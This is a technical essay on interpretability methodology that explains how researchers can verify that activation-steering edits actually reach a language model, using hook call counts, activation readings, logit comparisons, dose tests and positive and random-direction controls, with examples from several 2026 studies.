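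Faults that damage the output are easier to notice. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B often fell into repetition loops when generating text with TransformerLens, a hook-based interpretability library. Ordinary batched generation from the same weights produced loops less often.

A null can also be wrong when the hook works, so counting overturned nulls would not show how often hooks fail silently either. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) re-examined some representations that had been judged causally inert. The original ablations had run, but a newly trained probe could still recover the information they were supposed to remove. Removing that information from the activations more thoroughly reversed the conclusion.

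The counts in the software cases don't show how often steering hooks fail silently. The five bugs that Zavattari and colleagues found come from one project with unusually many checks. The four failures that Moreira reports in 12 projects all involve the same version of one tool, whose hook has nothing to do with model activations.

Some published null results come with evidence that the hook worked. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists broken hooks among nine threats to its null result and reports a separate test on refusals to address them. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to distinguish such papers from those without a check, rerun the original code for a sample of steering nulls with the original library versions, and record whether each edit reached the model. The estimate would still leave out unpublished nulls and experiments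 whose code was not released.

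## Which checks show that the edit arrived?

A few extra lines of code can record whether an edit reached the model. The useful checks cover the path from the hook call to the output probabilities, and each misses faults that another catches. Researchers should run them with the same batch size, precision, cache settings and compilation as the experiment itself.

### Counting the calls

With the KV cache on, generating N tokens takes N passes. If the researcher hooks three layers and generates 200 tokens, a counter inside the hook should reach 3 × 200 = 600. She should work out this number before the run, because almost any large count looks reassuring afterwards. Wrong totals often point to the cause:

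| Calls | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hook sits on another copy of the model, or the model bypasses it |
| 3 | The hook ran only during prefill, or only while the software compiled the model |
| 400 | One of the three layers has no working hook |
| 597 | The researcher registered the hooks after prefill |
| 1,200 | She registered each hook twice, which doubles the dose |

The last mistake is easy to make in a notebook, because rerunning the registration cell adds a second hook without removing the first.

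The predicted number of hook calls has to use the number of forward passes that actually ran. At three calls per pass, a reply that stops after 140 tokens gives 420 calls, and a batch keeps running until its longest reply ends. Inference engines may also split the prefill into chunks or check several new tokens in one pass, which changes the number of passes.

Counting token positions as well as calls helps detect some of these cases. For a 120-token prompt and a 200-token reply, each layer processes 319 positions: 120 in prefill and one in each of the 199 decode passes. If prefix caching supplies the first 112 prompt tokens, the hook still gets 200 calls per layer but processes only 207 positions.

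If a hook's call counter reaches the expected number, Python called the hook, but the edit may still not have reached the model. For example, a hook that edits a copy of the activation and has no return statement produces the same count. A low count doesn't prove that the edit failed, because a CUDA graph can repeat the edit on every replay without running the Python code that increments the counter.

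### Reading the edited activation

To see whether the tensor changed, the researcher can put one recording hook before the steering hook and another after it. PyTorch runs them in the order she registers them:

```python
seen = {}
def before(module, args, output):
    seen["before"] = output.detach().clone()
def after(module, args, output):
    seen["after"] = output.detach().clone()

layer.register_forward_hook(before)
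layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
layer.register_forward_hook(after)
```

This version assumes that the layer returns a single tensor. Both recordings come from the same pass, so their difference contains only the edit at this layer, even if she also steers earlier layers. Without the `.clone()` calls, a hook that edits in place would also change the tensor that `before` had saved, and the difference would be zero even though steering worked.

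The difference should equal αv at the intended tokens and zero everywhere else. Two numbers per token summarize it:

```python
delta = seen["after"].float() - seen["before"].float()
edit = alpha * v.float()
size = (delta @ edit) / (edit @ edit)
error = (delta - edit).norm(dim=-1) / edit.norm()
```

At a correctly steered token, `size` is close to 1 and `error` is close to 0. A lost edit gives a `size` of 0, a sign error gives −1, and a doubled edit gives 2.

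Rounding can affect `error` much more than `size`. Suppose αv has length 20 in a model of width 4,096, and every activation coordinate lies between 16 and 32, where bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If the rounding errors are roughly random, each is typically about 0.036, and together they have a length of about 2.3. `error` is then about 12% even if the hook works perfectly. Most of these rounding errors cancel in `size`, which should be within about 0.2% of 1.

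Comparing the steered activations with their expected values using PyTorch's `allclose` can miss a dead hook. The default tolerance is too strict for bfloat16, so a researcher may raise it to, say, 0.1 per coordinate. If the edit adds only 0.03 per coordinate, the check would then pass even if the edit were never applied. The tolerance has to be small compared with the edit.

Measuring the difference would also have helped in the POPE thread. The posted code suggested that either it never made an edit, which would make the difference exactly zero, or the cap shrank the edit, which would make the difference tiny. Bfloat16 rounding could also reduce a tiny difference to zero, in which case logging the computed edit inside the hook would show which had happened.

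#### Checking the tokens and the vector

A position check is weak if it uses the same code that chose the positions. If that code ignores padding and selects a padding token, the check will test that same token and pass. The researcher can instead print the text of every token whose activation changed and see whether these are the tokens she meant to steer. She should do this for every prompt in a batch, because checking only the first would miss a hook that fails to steer the rest.

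Vitenko reports that site and replay audits confirmed that the edits happened at eligible tokens, but does not describe how the audits worked. The paper also gives a SHA-256 hash of the steering vector, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The hash helps detect a wrong v, which comparing the difference with αv cannot do.

Researchers can also test the intervention code separately from the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) studied whether open models can report that someone has altered their activations, and it included each type of intervention only after running tests written for it. For attention heads, the tests use small made-up tensors to check that the edit changes only the chosen head and only during prefill. Another intervention needs the weights of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into learned features. If no path to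 the weights is given, the software raises an error instead of continuing without them.

Tests on made-up tensors are good at finding indexing mistakes, but they would pass even if the real model never called the hooked module. Ferrara therefore labels a component "validated" only if a targeted test established its behavior, and uses separate labels for components that have only been run on a real model and for those that exist only in the code.

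### Reading it again at the next layer

The output of layer 12 can contain αv even if layer 13 never received it. Another hook may have restored the original tensor, or the surrounding code may have used a different one. To check, the researcher can attach a pre-hook to layer 13, set to receive keyword arguments too, and compare the layer's input with the clean output of layer 12 from the same pass. The difference should again be αv.

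If a researcher could measure the activations only once, layer 13 would be the better place to do it, because that measurement reads the tensor that the later computation uses. The reading at layer 12 helps her locate the fault. If the edit is present at layer 12 and missing at layer 13, something discarded it in between.

vLLM splits the residual stream into two parts, so the researcher has to add them before measuring for this check. An ablation applied to only one part would look complete if the researcher measured that part alone.

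At later layers, the difference is no longer αv, because those layers respond to the edit. She can still check whether the activations differ between steered and unsteered runs of the same prompt. Ferrara made a similar comparison with a linear probe trained to distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. The interventions were at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

| Layer the probe read | Accuracy in Qwen | Accuracy in Mistral |
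|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 31 | No such layer | 100% |

Each accuracy was measured on 48 held-out activations, where chance is 50%, so 100% means no errors in a small test. The results are strong evidence that the changes reached later layers, although the models' own reports of the changes were no more accurate than chance.

The probe could miss edits that had arrived, so its 75% in Mistral does not mean that a quarter of them failed. It had to detect an altered activation without the unaltered one from the same prompt for comparison. It also read an average over all prompt tokens, which dilutes an edit made to only a few of them. Subtracting the unaltered activation from the altered one is a simpler and more sensitive way to check that an edit arrived.

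### Comparing the logits with a noise floor

For the next check, the researcher runs one fixed prompt with and without steering and compares the output logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. This covers most of the chain at once and needs no hooks besides the steering hook, so it works in an inference engine where recording hooks don't run.

The researcher first has to know how much the logits vary without an edit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 both times, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs split long sums among many threads, usually at higher precision, and the order can change with the batch size or the software version. For some operations, the order changes between runs of the same script.

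The noise floor is the difference between two runs that were meant to be identical. If the largest logit difference between two unsteered runs is 0.03, a difference of 0.02 under steering is no evidence of an edit, while a difference of 2 is strong evidence. Several pairs are better than one, since a single pair can match by luck. The unsteered runs should use the same batch size as the steered run.

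Some experiments measure the noise floor on final answers instead of logits. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Across eight unsteered runs, the prediction for each of the 65 buildings stayed the same, so a change under steering is probably due to the intervention. The logits may still have varied between those runs.

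Ferrara compared whole probability distributions. For an unaltered distribution p and an altered one q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

where the sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and ln 2, about 0.69, if they share no possible token. If the choice is between refusing and complying, a fall in the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a divergence of about 0.03.

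Ferrara averaged the divergence over fixed text, so that both runs predicted the same tokens in the same context. The interventions produced an average of 0.234 in Qwen and 0.057 in Mistral. An average can hide individual runs with no change, so a researcher should check the value for each run, which Ferrara's software records.

Steering at the wrong layer also changes the logits, so a change in the logits does not show that the edit was the intended one. A single forward pass on a prompt tests only prefill. To test decode, the researcher can feed the model a fixed reply one token at a time with the cache on and compare the logits after each token.

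#### Replaying a saved reply

A replay can show whether steering worked in a finished run. The researcher passes the saved text through the model once with the hook and once without it, and compares the probability of each token that the original run produced.

Vitenko did this for 789 steered answers, about 1.9 million tokens, to find out whether edits build up in the KV cache. As intended, the edit had a large direct effect on tokens right after a steered paragraph break, where the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. It had almost no direct effect on the other tokens, where the median was 1.00 and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

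The same numbers are good evidence that the hook worked during the original generation, although Vitenko does not use them that way. Let p be a token's probability with the hook and q its probability without it. If the hook had been dead, the tokens would have come from q, and the average ratio would have been at most

Σ q · (p/q) = Σ p = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 793 in at most 1 of every 793 cases. Vitenko found ratios at least that large after about half of the steered breaks, assuming the reported ratio is p divided by q. The bound is exact only if the replay uses the same sampling settings as the generation, but the observed rate is far enough above the bound to allow for considerable error.

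### A very large dose and a zero dose

Researchers can test the edit quickly, without recording activations, by increasing its strength until the output breaks. If the edit is ten times as long as the activation and roughly perpendicular to it, the next normalization step shrinks the original activation to about a tenth of its usual size. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for almost every steered token, and the reply should turn into nonsense or repetition. If the reply reads normally, the edit almost certainly did not arrive where the researcher intended.

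A "very large" edit has to be larger than people might expect. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, steered Llama-3.3-70B along a direction for asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Even with the largest edits, which were about as long as the median activation, the replies stayed fluent and on topic, although steering changed the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 0% in one direction and 86% in the other. In Zhou's model, edits about a seventh as long as the activations, at layers 22 to 24, cut accuracy on an emotion-recognition task from 61% to 34%, where chance is 25%.

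If a large dose disrupts the reply, that shows the edit can reach the model's activations, but not that it did so at the experimental dose. An edit that bfloat16 rounding erases at the experimental dose will survive at a hundred times that dose. The disruption also gives no evidence about what the direction represents, since nearly any vector of that length would do the same damage.

#### Why zero dose is not enough

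A common test sets the steering strength to zero and confirms that the output matches the baseline. A working hook and one that fails silently both pass, because neither changes the activations, so the test can't show whether the edit arrived.

Running the model with the hook attached, but set to leave the activations unchanged, shows whether the hook alters the model by itself. The hook might convert the activations to another precision, return the wrong item of a tuple, or make PyTorch switch to a slower code path that rounds differently. This run is like a sham procedure in medicine, which reproduces everything about a treatment except the active part. The right setting is α = 0 for an intervention that adds to the activations and a factor of 1 for one that multiplies them, since a factor of 0 would erase them.

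Not all researchers use "sham" this way. Ferrara's sham runs omit the intervention altogether, so they measure how often a model reports a change when there was none. That suits the study's purpose, but these runs would not detect a side effect of the hook itself.

Before the analysis, Zhou confirmed that the logits at zero dose were bit-for-bit identical with and without the hooks. But Zhou's hook returns the original tensor when the dose is zero, so this test never runs the line that adds the vector. A mistake in that line, such as a vector in the wrong precision, would show up only at another dose. The positive and negative doses tested that line. They raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model recognised from 27% to 76% and lowered it to 0%, respectively.

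Jalal-Kamali used zero dose to compare the local copy of Llama, on which the steering ran, with the hosted version that had produced the study's original replies. Of the 50 local replies, 48 got the same label as the hosted ones. That is good evidence that the two versions behaved alike, but a hook that did nothing would have given the same result. The changes at the other doses show that this hook worked.

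A zero-dose test therefore needs a non-zero dose beside it, run through the same code and compared on logits:

| Zero dose against no hook | Non-zero dose against zero dose | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The dose reaches the output, and the hook has no visible side effects |
| Same | Same | The intervention is probably a silent no-op |
| Different | Different | The dose works, but the hook also changes the model by itself |
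| Different | Same | The hook changes the model but ignores the dose, for example because a CUDA graph has frozen it |

"Same" here means within the noise floor.

### What identical outputs mean

Researchers often first suspect a dead hook when the steered replies match the baseline word for word. The longer the matching text, the more suspicious the match. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, a working edit changes the text only if it makes a different token the most probable.

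Suppose a working edit has a 1% chance of changing any given token, independently of the others. Fifty one-word answers would then have about a 61% chance of all matching the baseline. A single 200-token reply would have about a 13% chance of matching, and fifty such replies would almost never all match. Matching outputs are therefore strong evidence of a dead hook when the replies are long, but only weak evidence when they are yes/no answers.

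Jalal-Kamali used this kind of comparison to defend a null result. Besides adding the direction, Jalal-Kamali removed it at all 80 layers and, as a control, removed a random direction in a separate run. The random ablation hardly changed the number of clarifying questions, which fell from 21 to 19 of 50 in one half of the data and stayed at 23 of 50 in the other. But it changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in the first half and 44 of the 50 in the second, so Jalal-Kamali concluded that the ablation had taken effect and the behavior had persisted.

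This is a good argument, and the edit was small. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, removing a random direction typically subtracts a component only about 1% as long as the activation. Repeating this at every layer was enough to reword most of the replies.

Replies can also change when the hook has failed. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding differences on a GPU can swap them, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Counting how many replies differ between two runs without a hook would show how many of the 42 and 44 changes to attribute to the ablation. If the software samples tokens at random instead of picking the most probable one, replies will usually differ whether or not the hook works.

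Logits are better evidence than text, both that an edit arrived and that it didn't. Even an edit with no effect on behaviour will normally change some logits slightly. If repeated unsteered runs give bit-identical logits and the steered run matches them, the edit probably never reached anything the output depends on. This can happen even when the edit reached the tensor, for example if it was applied to a padding token, or at the last layer to a token other than the final one.

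### Diagnosing a null with identical outputs

An invented case shows how the checks work together. A researcher steers layers 12, 13 and 14 of a model in bfloat16 on 400 prompts, in batches of 16, with greedy decoding and replies of exactly 200 tokens. The refusal rate is 40% with and without steering, and all 400 replies match the baseline word for word. Her hook is:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
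    h = output.float()
    h += alpha * v
    print((h - output.float()).norm(dim=-1))
```

1. She runs one fixed prompt twice without hooks. The logits match to the last bit, so the noise floor in this set-up is zero as far as one pair of runs can show.
2. She runs the same prompt with steering. The logits still match to the last bit, so greedy decoding isn't hiding a small effect.
3. She counts the calls. Each batch gives 600, as predicted, which rules out a bypassed layer or a hook on the wrong copy of the model.
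4. She looks at the printed lengths. Every token shows an edit of length 6, exactly what she asked for.
5. She adds the `before` and `after` hooks. Their difference is zero at every token.

Together, the fourth and fifth results show that the edit exists inside the function but is missing from the output tensor. Because the model runs in bfloat16, `.float()` made a copy, and the printed length was the length of that copy.

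She adds `return h.to(output.dtype)` at the end of the function and repeats the checks. Now `size` is between 0.99 and 1.01 at every token of all 16 prompts in a batch, and each following layer receives the edited tensor. The logits on the fixed prompt change by up to 1.8. At zero dose they match the baseline again, and at a very large dose the replies turn into repeated words.

Then she reruns the 400 prompts. If the refusal rate is still 40%, she has a null result for the causal effect of this vector at these layers and this steering strength.

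### Which check catches which fault?

The table is for a normal dose except where the column gives another. The logit column refers to one real prompt in a single prefill pass.

| Fault | Call count | Reading at the site | Reading at the next layer | Logits | Very large dose | Zero dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never calls the hook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hook works in prefill but not in decode | Yes | If she records every pass | If she records every pass | No | Usually not | No |
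| The hook edits a copy or returns nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later code discards the edit | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rounding erases the edit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only the first prompt in each batch gets the edit | No | If she reads every prompt | If she reads every prompt | No | If she reads every reply | No |
| The edit lands on padding | No | If she prints the tokens | If she prints the tokens | If the test prompt has padding | Yes | No |
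| The edit lands on the wrong word | No | If she prints the tokens | If she prints the tokens | No | No | No |
| The hook is on the wrong layer | No | No | If she looks up the next layer separately | No | No | No |
| The steering vector is wrong | No | If she compares it with a trusted copy | If she compares it with a trusted copy | No | No | No |
| Ablation misses part of vLLM's split residual stream | No | If she reads the sum | If she reads the sum | No | Does not apply | No |
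| A CUDA graph has frozen the dose | No | If the graph also records the reading | If the graph also records the reading | If she compares two doses | Yes, unless the frozen dose is very large too | Only if the frozen dose is not zero |
| The hook changes the model even without an edit | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

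## What does a positive control add?

A positive control is an intervention already known to work, run through the same setup as the one being tested. Suppose a researcher steers layer 12 with her harmfulness vector and the refusal rate stays at 40%. She then runs the same script on the same prompts with a vector that has reliably raised refusals at this layer before. If the refusal rate rises to 60%, her experiment can detect an effect of that size. If it stays at 40%, she can't conclude anything about harmfulness from the first result.

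Reading the edited activation shows only that the edit was applied. It can't reveal a dose too small to change any answer, or a refusal classifier that gives every reply the same label. A positive control also tests these later steps, because its effect has to appear in the final score. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a passed control lowers the probability of a dead hook and supports the assumed power of 0.9. A failed control doesn't locate the fault, so the researcher still needs the more specific checks.

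### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

A positive control establishes what clinical researchers call assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the American edition of an international guideline, ICH E10, which EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* lists as in force in Europe.

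A trial that finds one treatment better than another has shown that it can detect a difference between treatments. If a drug does no better than placebo, the trial hasn't shown this, so either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have distinguished a working drug from placebo.

The guideline recommends a three-arm trial to separate the two explanations. Some patients get the new drug, some get placebo, and some get a drug already known to work. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one doesn't, the result counts against the new drug. If neither beats placebo, the trial lacked assay sensitivity.

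The guideline's advice on side effects applies even more directly to a steering null. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does.

A positive control also has to work reliably. According to the FDA text, standard drugs for depression, anxiety and angina are effective, but well-run trials often fail to distinguish them from placebo. A steering vector that worked once, in another model, is a weak control for the same reason, because if it fails, the fault may lie in the vector rather than the setup. The researcher should first establish the effect in her own model, preferably with separate code.

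### Can any real effect pass the test?

A positive control can also test the statistics. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed a strict test of whether a steering effect is specific to the intended direction. Their main case was a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. The vector failed the full test, and they argue that failing this test can't be interpreted until some real effect has passed it.

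An early version of the test was impossible to pass. It compared the real vector with 100 vectors from each of three comparison families, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. Correcting for three comparisons raised that to about 0.03, above the threshold of 0.01. With 320 vectors per family, the smallest corrected p-value is 3/321, or about 0.0093, so a large enough effect can pass.

As a positive control, Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. They compared it with a detoxification vector, and ran both in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 512 test items each. They chose a layer for each of the four combinations of model and behaviour before looking at any steering results. They picked the layer with the highest coherence, which presumably measures how well each prompt pair's activation difference agrees with the average of the others,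 and chose the lower layer if there was a tie.

Each real vector then competed with 999 vectors from each of these families:

- Isotropic vectors point in random directions in the whole activation space.
- PCA vectors point in random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized vectors average the same prompt-pair differences as the real vector, after reversing half of them at random.

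To pass, a vector had to beat all three families on both its average effect and its 26th-smallest effect among the 512 items, roughly the fifth percentile. The second requirement helps exclude vectors that have a high average effect but do nothing or backfire on many items.

| Model | Behaviour | Layer | Average effect | 26th-smallest effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 20 | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
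| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 28 | 1.12 | −0.285 | No pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 24 | 1.23 | 0.534 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 18 | 2.65 | 0.611 | Pass |

The French vector passed in both models, so the test can be passed. But the passes depend on the assumption behind the sign-randomized comparison, that each pair's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative if the intended concept plays no part. None of the three passes held up in a conservative sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10, which presumably lets those odds depart from even by about 10%.

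The French control in Qwen ran at layer 20, so it does not show that the hook worked at layer 28, where the sycophancy vector was applied. But the sycophancy vector changed the sycophancy score by +4.23 and the reversed vector changed it by −3.90, which could not have happened if that hook had failed. It was still unclear whether the test was sensitive enough to detect an effect of that size.

#### Controls of graded strength

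Luo and colleagues answered part of this with a series of artificial vectors. They computed the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest, and mixed it with a perpendicular direction:

ṽ(t) = ‖v‖ (t ĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂)

Here ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1, n̂ is the perpendicular direction, also of length 1, and t sets how closely the vector follows the gradient. Each value of t had four versions, with their strength adjusted in the same way as for the real vector. A value of t counted as detected if at least three of its four versions beat the 95th percentile of every comparison family, this time with 100 vectors per family.

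| t | Average effect | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.27 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 3.94 | No |
| 0.10 | 3.42 | No |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | No |
| 0.02 | 1.70 | No |

This version of the test missed an effect of 3.94, which is 93% of the sycophancy vector's, so a vector's failure to pass is weak evidence that it has no specific effect. The detection limit is this high mostly because of the sign-randomized family. Against isotropic vectors alone, the limit is between t = 0.05 and t = 0.07, even under the main audit's stricter rule.

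The series covers only the average effect. The sycophancy vector failed the requirement on the weakest items against all three families, but nobody has calibrated that requirement.

### A null with a weak control

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used a positive control in a study that found a null result. They studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, they built a difference-of-means vector at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described a settled outcome and the other an open one. The settled prompt lay further along the vector's direction than the open one in 91% of 756 held-out pairs, and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a gambling or investment decision.

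They then added the vector at the last token while the model answered those decision prompts with a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. Average wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including the negative one. Average risk ratings moved by less than 0.1, and the median change was zero throughout.

The median change can be zero even when steering affects many prompts. If steering raised the wager by 100 francs on 40% of prompts and had no effect on the rest, the median change would be zero and the average would be 40 francs. The observed averages are much smaller than 40 francs, but Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals for them.

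In the control, the model labeled each situation as "realized" or "paper". Accuracy was 52.0% without steering, 51.5% at a strength of +100 and 51.2% at −100. But accuracy is the wrong measure here, because the hook pushes every prompt in the same direction and half of the prompts describe realized outcomes. If steering had worked perfectly and turned every answer into "realized", accuracy would have been exactly 50%.

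The share of "realized" answers is more informative. It rose from 14.0% to 19.8% at +100 and fell to 12.0% at −100, both in the expected direction. Walsh and Barkett compared the labels' probabilities directly instead of sampling text, so randomness in text generation can't explain the shift. This is modest evidence that the edit reached the model. They also corrected for the model's general preference between the labels separately at each strength. If they measured that preference with the hook active, the correction would have removed part of the steering effect, so the true shift may have been larger.

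The control still says little about the wagers, because it differed from the main experiment in several ways:

- It used a vector built from all the prompt pairs instead of only the training pairs.
- It used strengths of −100, 0 and +100, while the main runs used −50, 0, +50, +75, +100 and +150.
- It scored label probabilities, while the main runs extracted numbers from generated text.
- Some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

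There was also no earlier evidence that this direction changes the labels, so even a complete failure would have been ambiguous.

The number extraction step most needed a control. Of 648 prompts, only 473 to 483 gave usable pairs of steered and unsteered answers, depending on the steering strength. At strength −50, 222 steered replies did not contain exactly two integers. If steering affects which replies break the format, the analysis may have dropped some of the prompts that steering affected most.

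Walsh and Barkett argue that the dose was not simply too low, since a negative dose should then have produced at least some reversal. But a dose too weak to change most answers would not reliably reverse them either. The dose can be compared with the natural difference between settled and open situations, which were 137 units apart along the direction on the decision prompts. If the steering strengths use the same units, the largest edit, at 150, was about as big as that difference. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that edits of natural size had almost no effect in two models, while the much larger vectors that researchers normally use did change the answers.

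The null therefore supports only the claim that adding this vector to the last token at layer 18, at these strengths, did not produce a large and consistent change in the answers that the script could read. Walsh and Barkett also limit their null to this configuration. The null is poor evidence that the distinction between settled and open outcomes has no effect on the model's wagers. A better control would take a vector from prompts with explicit requests for large or small bets, add it at the same token and layer, and score the answers with the same number-extraction code.

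### A control that stops inside the model

Some controls measure an internal quantity instead of behaviour. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, trained a linear probe at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to estimate an object's position in a scene from the activations at the object's image tokens. They then used the probe's weights to compute a vector that should move the estimated x-coordinate by a chosen amount without changing the other two coordinates.

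A hook added the probe's vector to one object's tokens. For comparison, Wang and Gao used a random vector of the same length from the probe's null space, the set of directions that do not change its estimate. In 60 trials with each vector, the estimate moved in the intended direction 54 times with the probe's vector and 29 times with the null-space vector. Chance would give 30. When they asked for a shift of 0.30, the average shift was 0.091 with the probe's vector and 0.001 with the null-space vector.

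This is a useful check that the edit was delivered. If the probe had read the exact tensor that the hook edited, the shifts would have been 0.30 and 0. The hook edits the input to layer 12, so the probe presumably reads that layer's output, and part of the edit remained after that layer.

Wang and Gao conclude that the model uses this direction to locate objects. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because they measured a change in their probe's estimate and did not score any of the model's answers. A vector designed to shift a probe's estimate would do so even if the probe had been trained on arbitrary labels. The null-space vector helps rule out a general disturbance, but it is designed to have no direct effect on the probe's estimate.

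If Wang and Gao had also asked the model where the object was and found no change, this control would have shown that the edit reached the object's tokens, but not that their questions could detect a change in the model's beliefs about position.

### How a control can pass while the main test is broken

A positive control covers only the parts of the apparatus that it shares with the main test. Each difference between them leaves room for a fault that affects one and not the other:

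| How the control differs | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|
| It steers another layer | The name pattern finds layer 20 but not layer 28 |
| It uses a larger dose | Bfloat16 rounding erases the smaller edit |
| It steers every token, while the main test steers one word | Padding moves the word, so the main edit lands elsewhere |
| It compares token probabilities, while the main test reads generated text | The script discards the replies that steering changed |
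| It runs one prompt at a time | The hook steers only the first prompt of each batch |

Scoring alone can make a steering effect disappear. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random vectors of the same length under different ways of encoding the answers. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original encoding, 5.49 when the model answered directly, and zero with the encoding reversed. Presumably the vectors pushed towards both an answer's meaning and its label, and reversing the labels made these pushes oppose each other. A positive control scored with the original labels would have passed easily and given false confidence in a null result obtained with the reversed labels.

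A positive control with a very large effect can pass even when it runs through the same faulty hook. If the hook steers only the first prompt in each batch of 16, and the control vector turns every steered reply into French, then 25 of 400 replies come out in French, against none in the baseline. The control easily passes a significance test. With the target vector, the same hook would raise the refusal rate by only about one percentage point, as in the earlier example, and the researcher would report a null. She could catch the fault by checking whether the control produced its usual 400 French replies, instead of whether it had any effect.

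The ideal control therefore differs from the experiment only in the numbers in `v`. It uses the same layer, tokens, relative dose, prompts, batch size and scoring, and its expected effect is about as large as the smallest effect the researcher cares about. Even this control would not detect a wrong target vector.

Often there is no known vector that changes the behaviour at the chosen layer. A researcher can instead use the gradient of the behaviour score, because a small enough step along it raises the score as long as the gradient isn't zero. A step large enough to change behaviour may not raise it, so the researcher has to test the control too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this kind that removes the gradient direction for a concept's token and checks whether predictions of that concept suffer more than other predictions. At two layers of a small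 model, Pythia-160m, the test detected 79% and 100% of these removals. In the larger Pythia-410m it detected 55%, and in 19% of cases the removal hurt other predictions more than those of the concept. The paper's experiments used the control only where this wrong-direction rate was below 10%. Both that rate and the detection rate were calculated from the same score, so the high detection rates partly reflect the selection.

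### Random directions and false positives

A positive control can't show that the intended direction caused a change in behaviour. Damage from a large edit can look like an effect, as it probably did in Zolfaghari's Llama runs. A random-direction control guards against this by sending arbitrary vectors through the same hook.

| Known vector | Target vector | Random vectors | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
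| Usual effect | No effect | No effect | A null for effects of at least the control's size |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The experiment may be unable to detect anything |
| Usual effect | Effect | No effect | The effect depends on the direction |
| Usual effect | Effect | Equal effect | Probably a general disturbance |

The second row shows the result of a dead hook. Researchers who used only random directions as controls would see two unchanged scores and could mistake them for a clean null.

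The simplest version gives the random vectors the same length as the real one. But vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently. Luo and colleagues measured the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on unrelated prompts,

KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the unsteered distribution over next tokens and q the steered one. For a small edit cv, this is about ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how strongly the output reacts to movement in each direction. Length alone does not determine vᵀFv. They therefore adjusted c separately for each vector until the average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour score. This is an impact-matched control.

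*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests steering vectors at 109 combinations of settings against three kinds of control: vectors matched on length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors matched on KL divergence. The real vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 while all three controls stayed near zero, so general disturbance is a poor explanation of the gain.

In the sycophancy audit, isotropic random vectors at matched impact raised the score by 1.12 on average, about 26% of the real vector's 4.23. Without this comparison, a reader would credit the whole 4.23 to the intended direction. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) reached 73% of its effect. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but many different directions may work nearly as well.

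A real effect can fail a comparison with shuffled labels because some shuffled vectors may closely resemble the real one. If all prompt pairs had exactly the same activation difference, reversing some of them would change only the average's length or sign. After rescaling, every shuffled vector would be the original or its negative, unless the differences cancelled completely. The sycophancy data partly resembled this case. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one, and the four of 320 that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines, which requires no further model runs.

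Even a direction that beats every random vector may not represent what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. Steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right by more than the margin they had set in advance, as would a vector that makes the model contradict people.

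## If the edit arrived and behaviour did not change, what explains the null?

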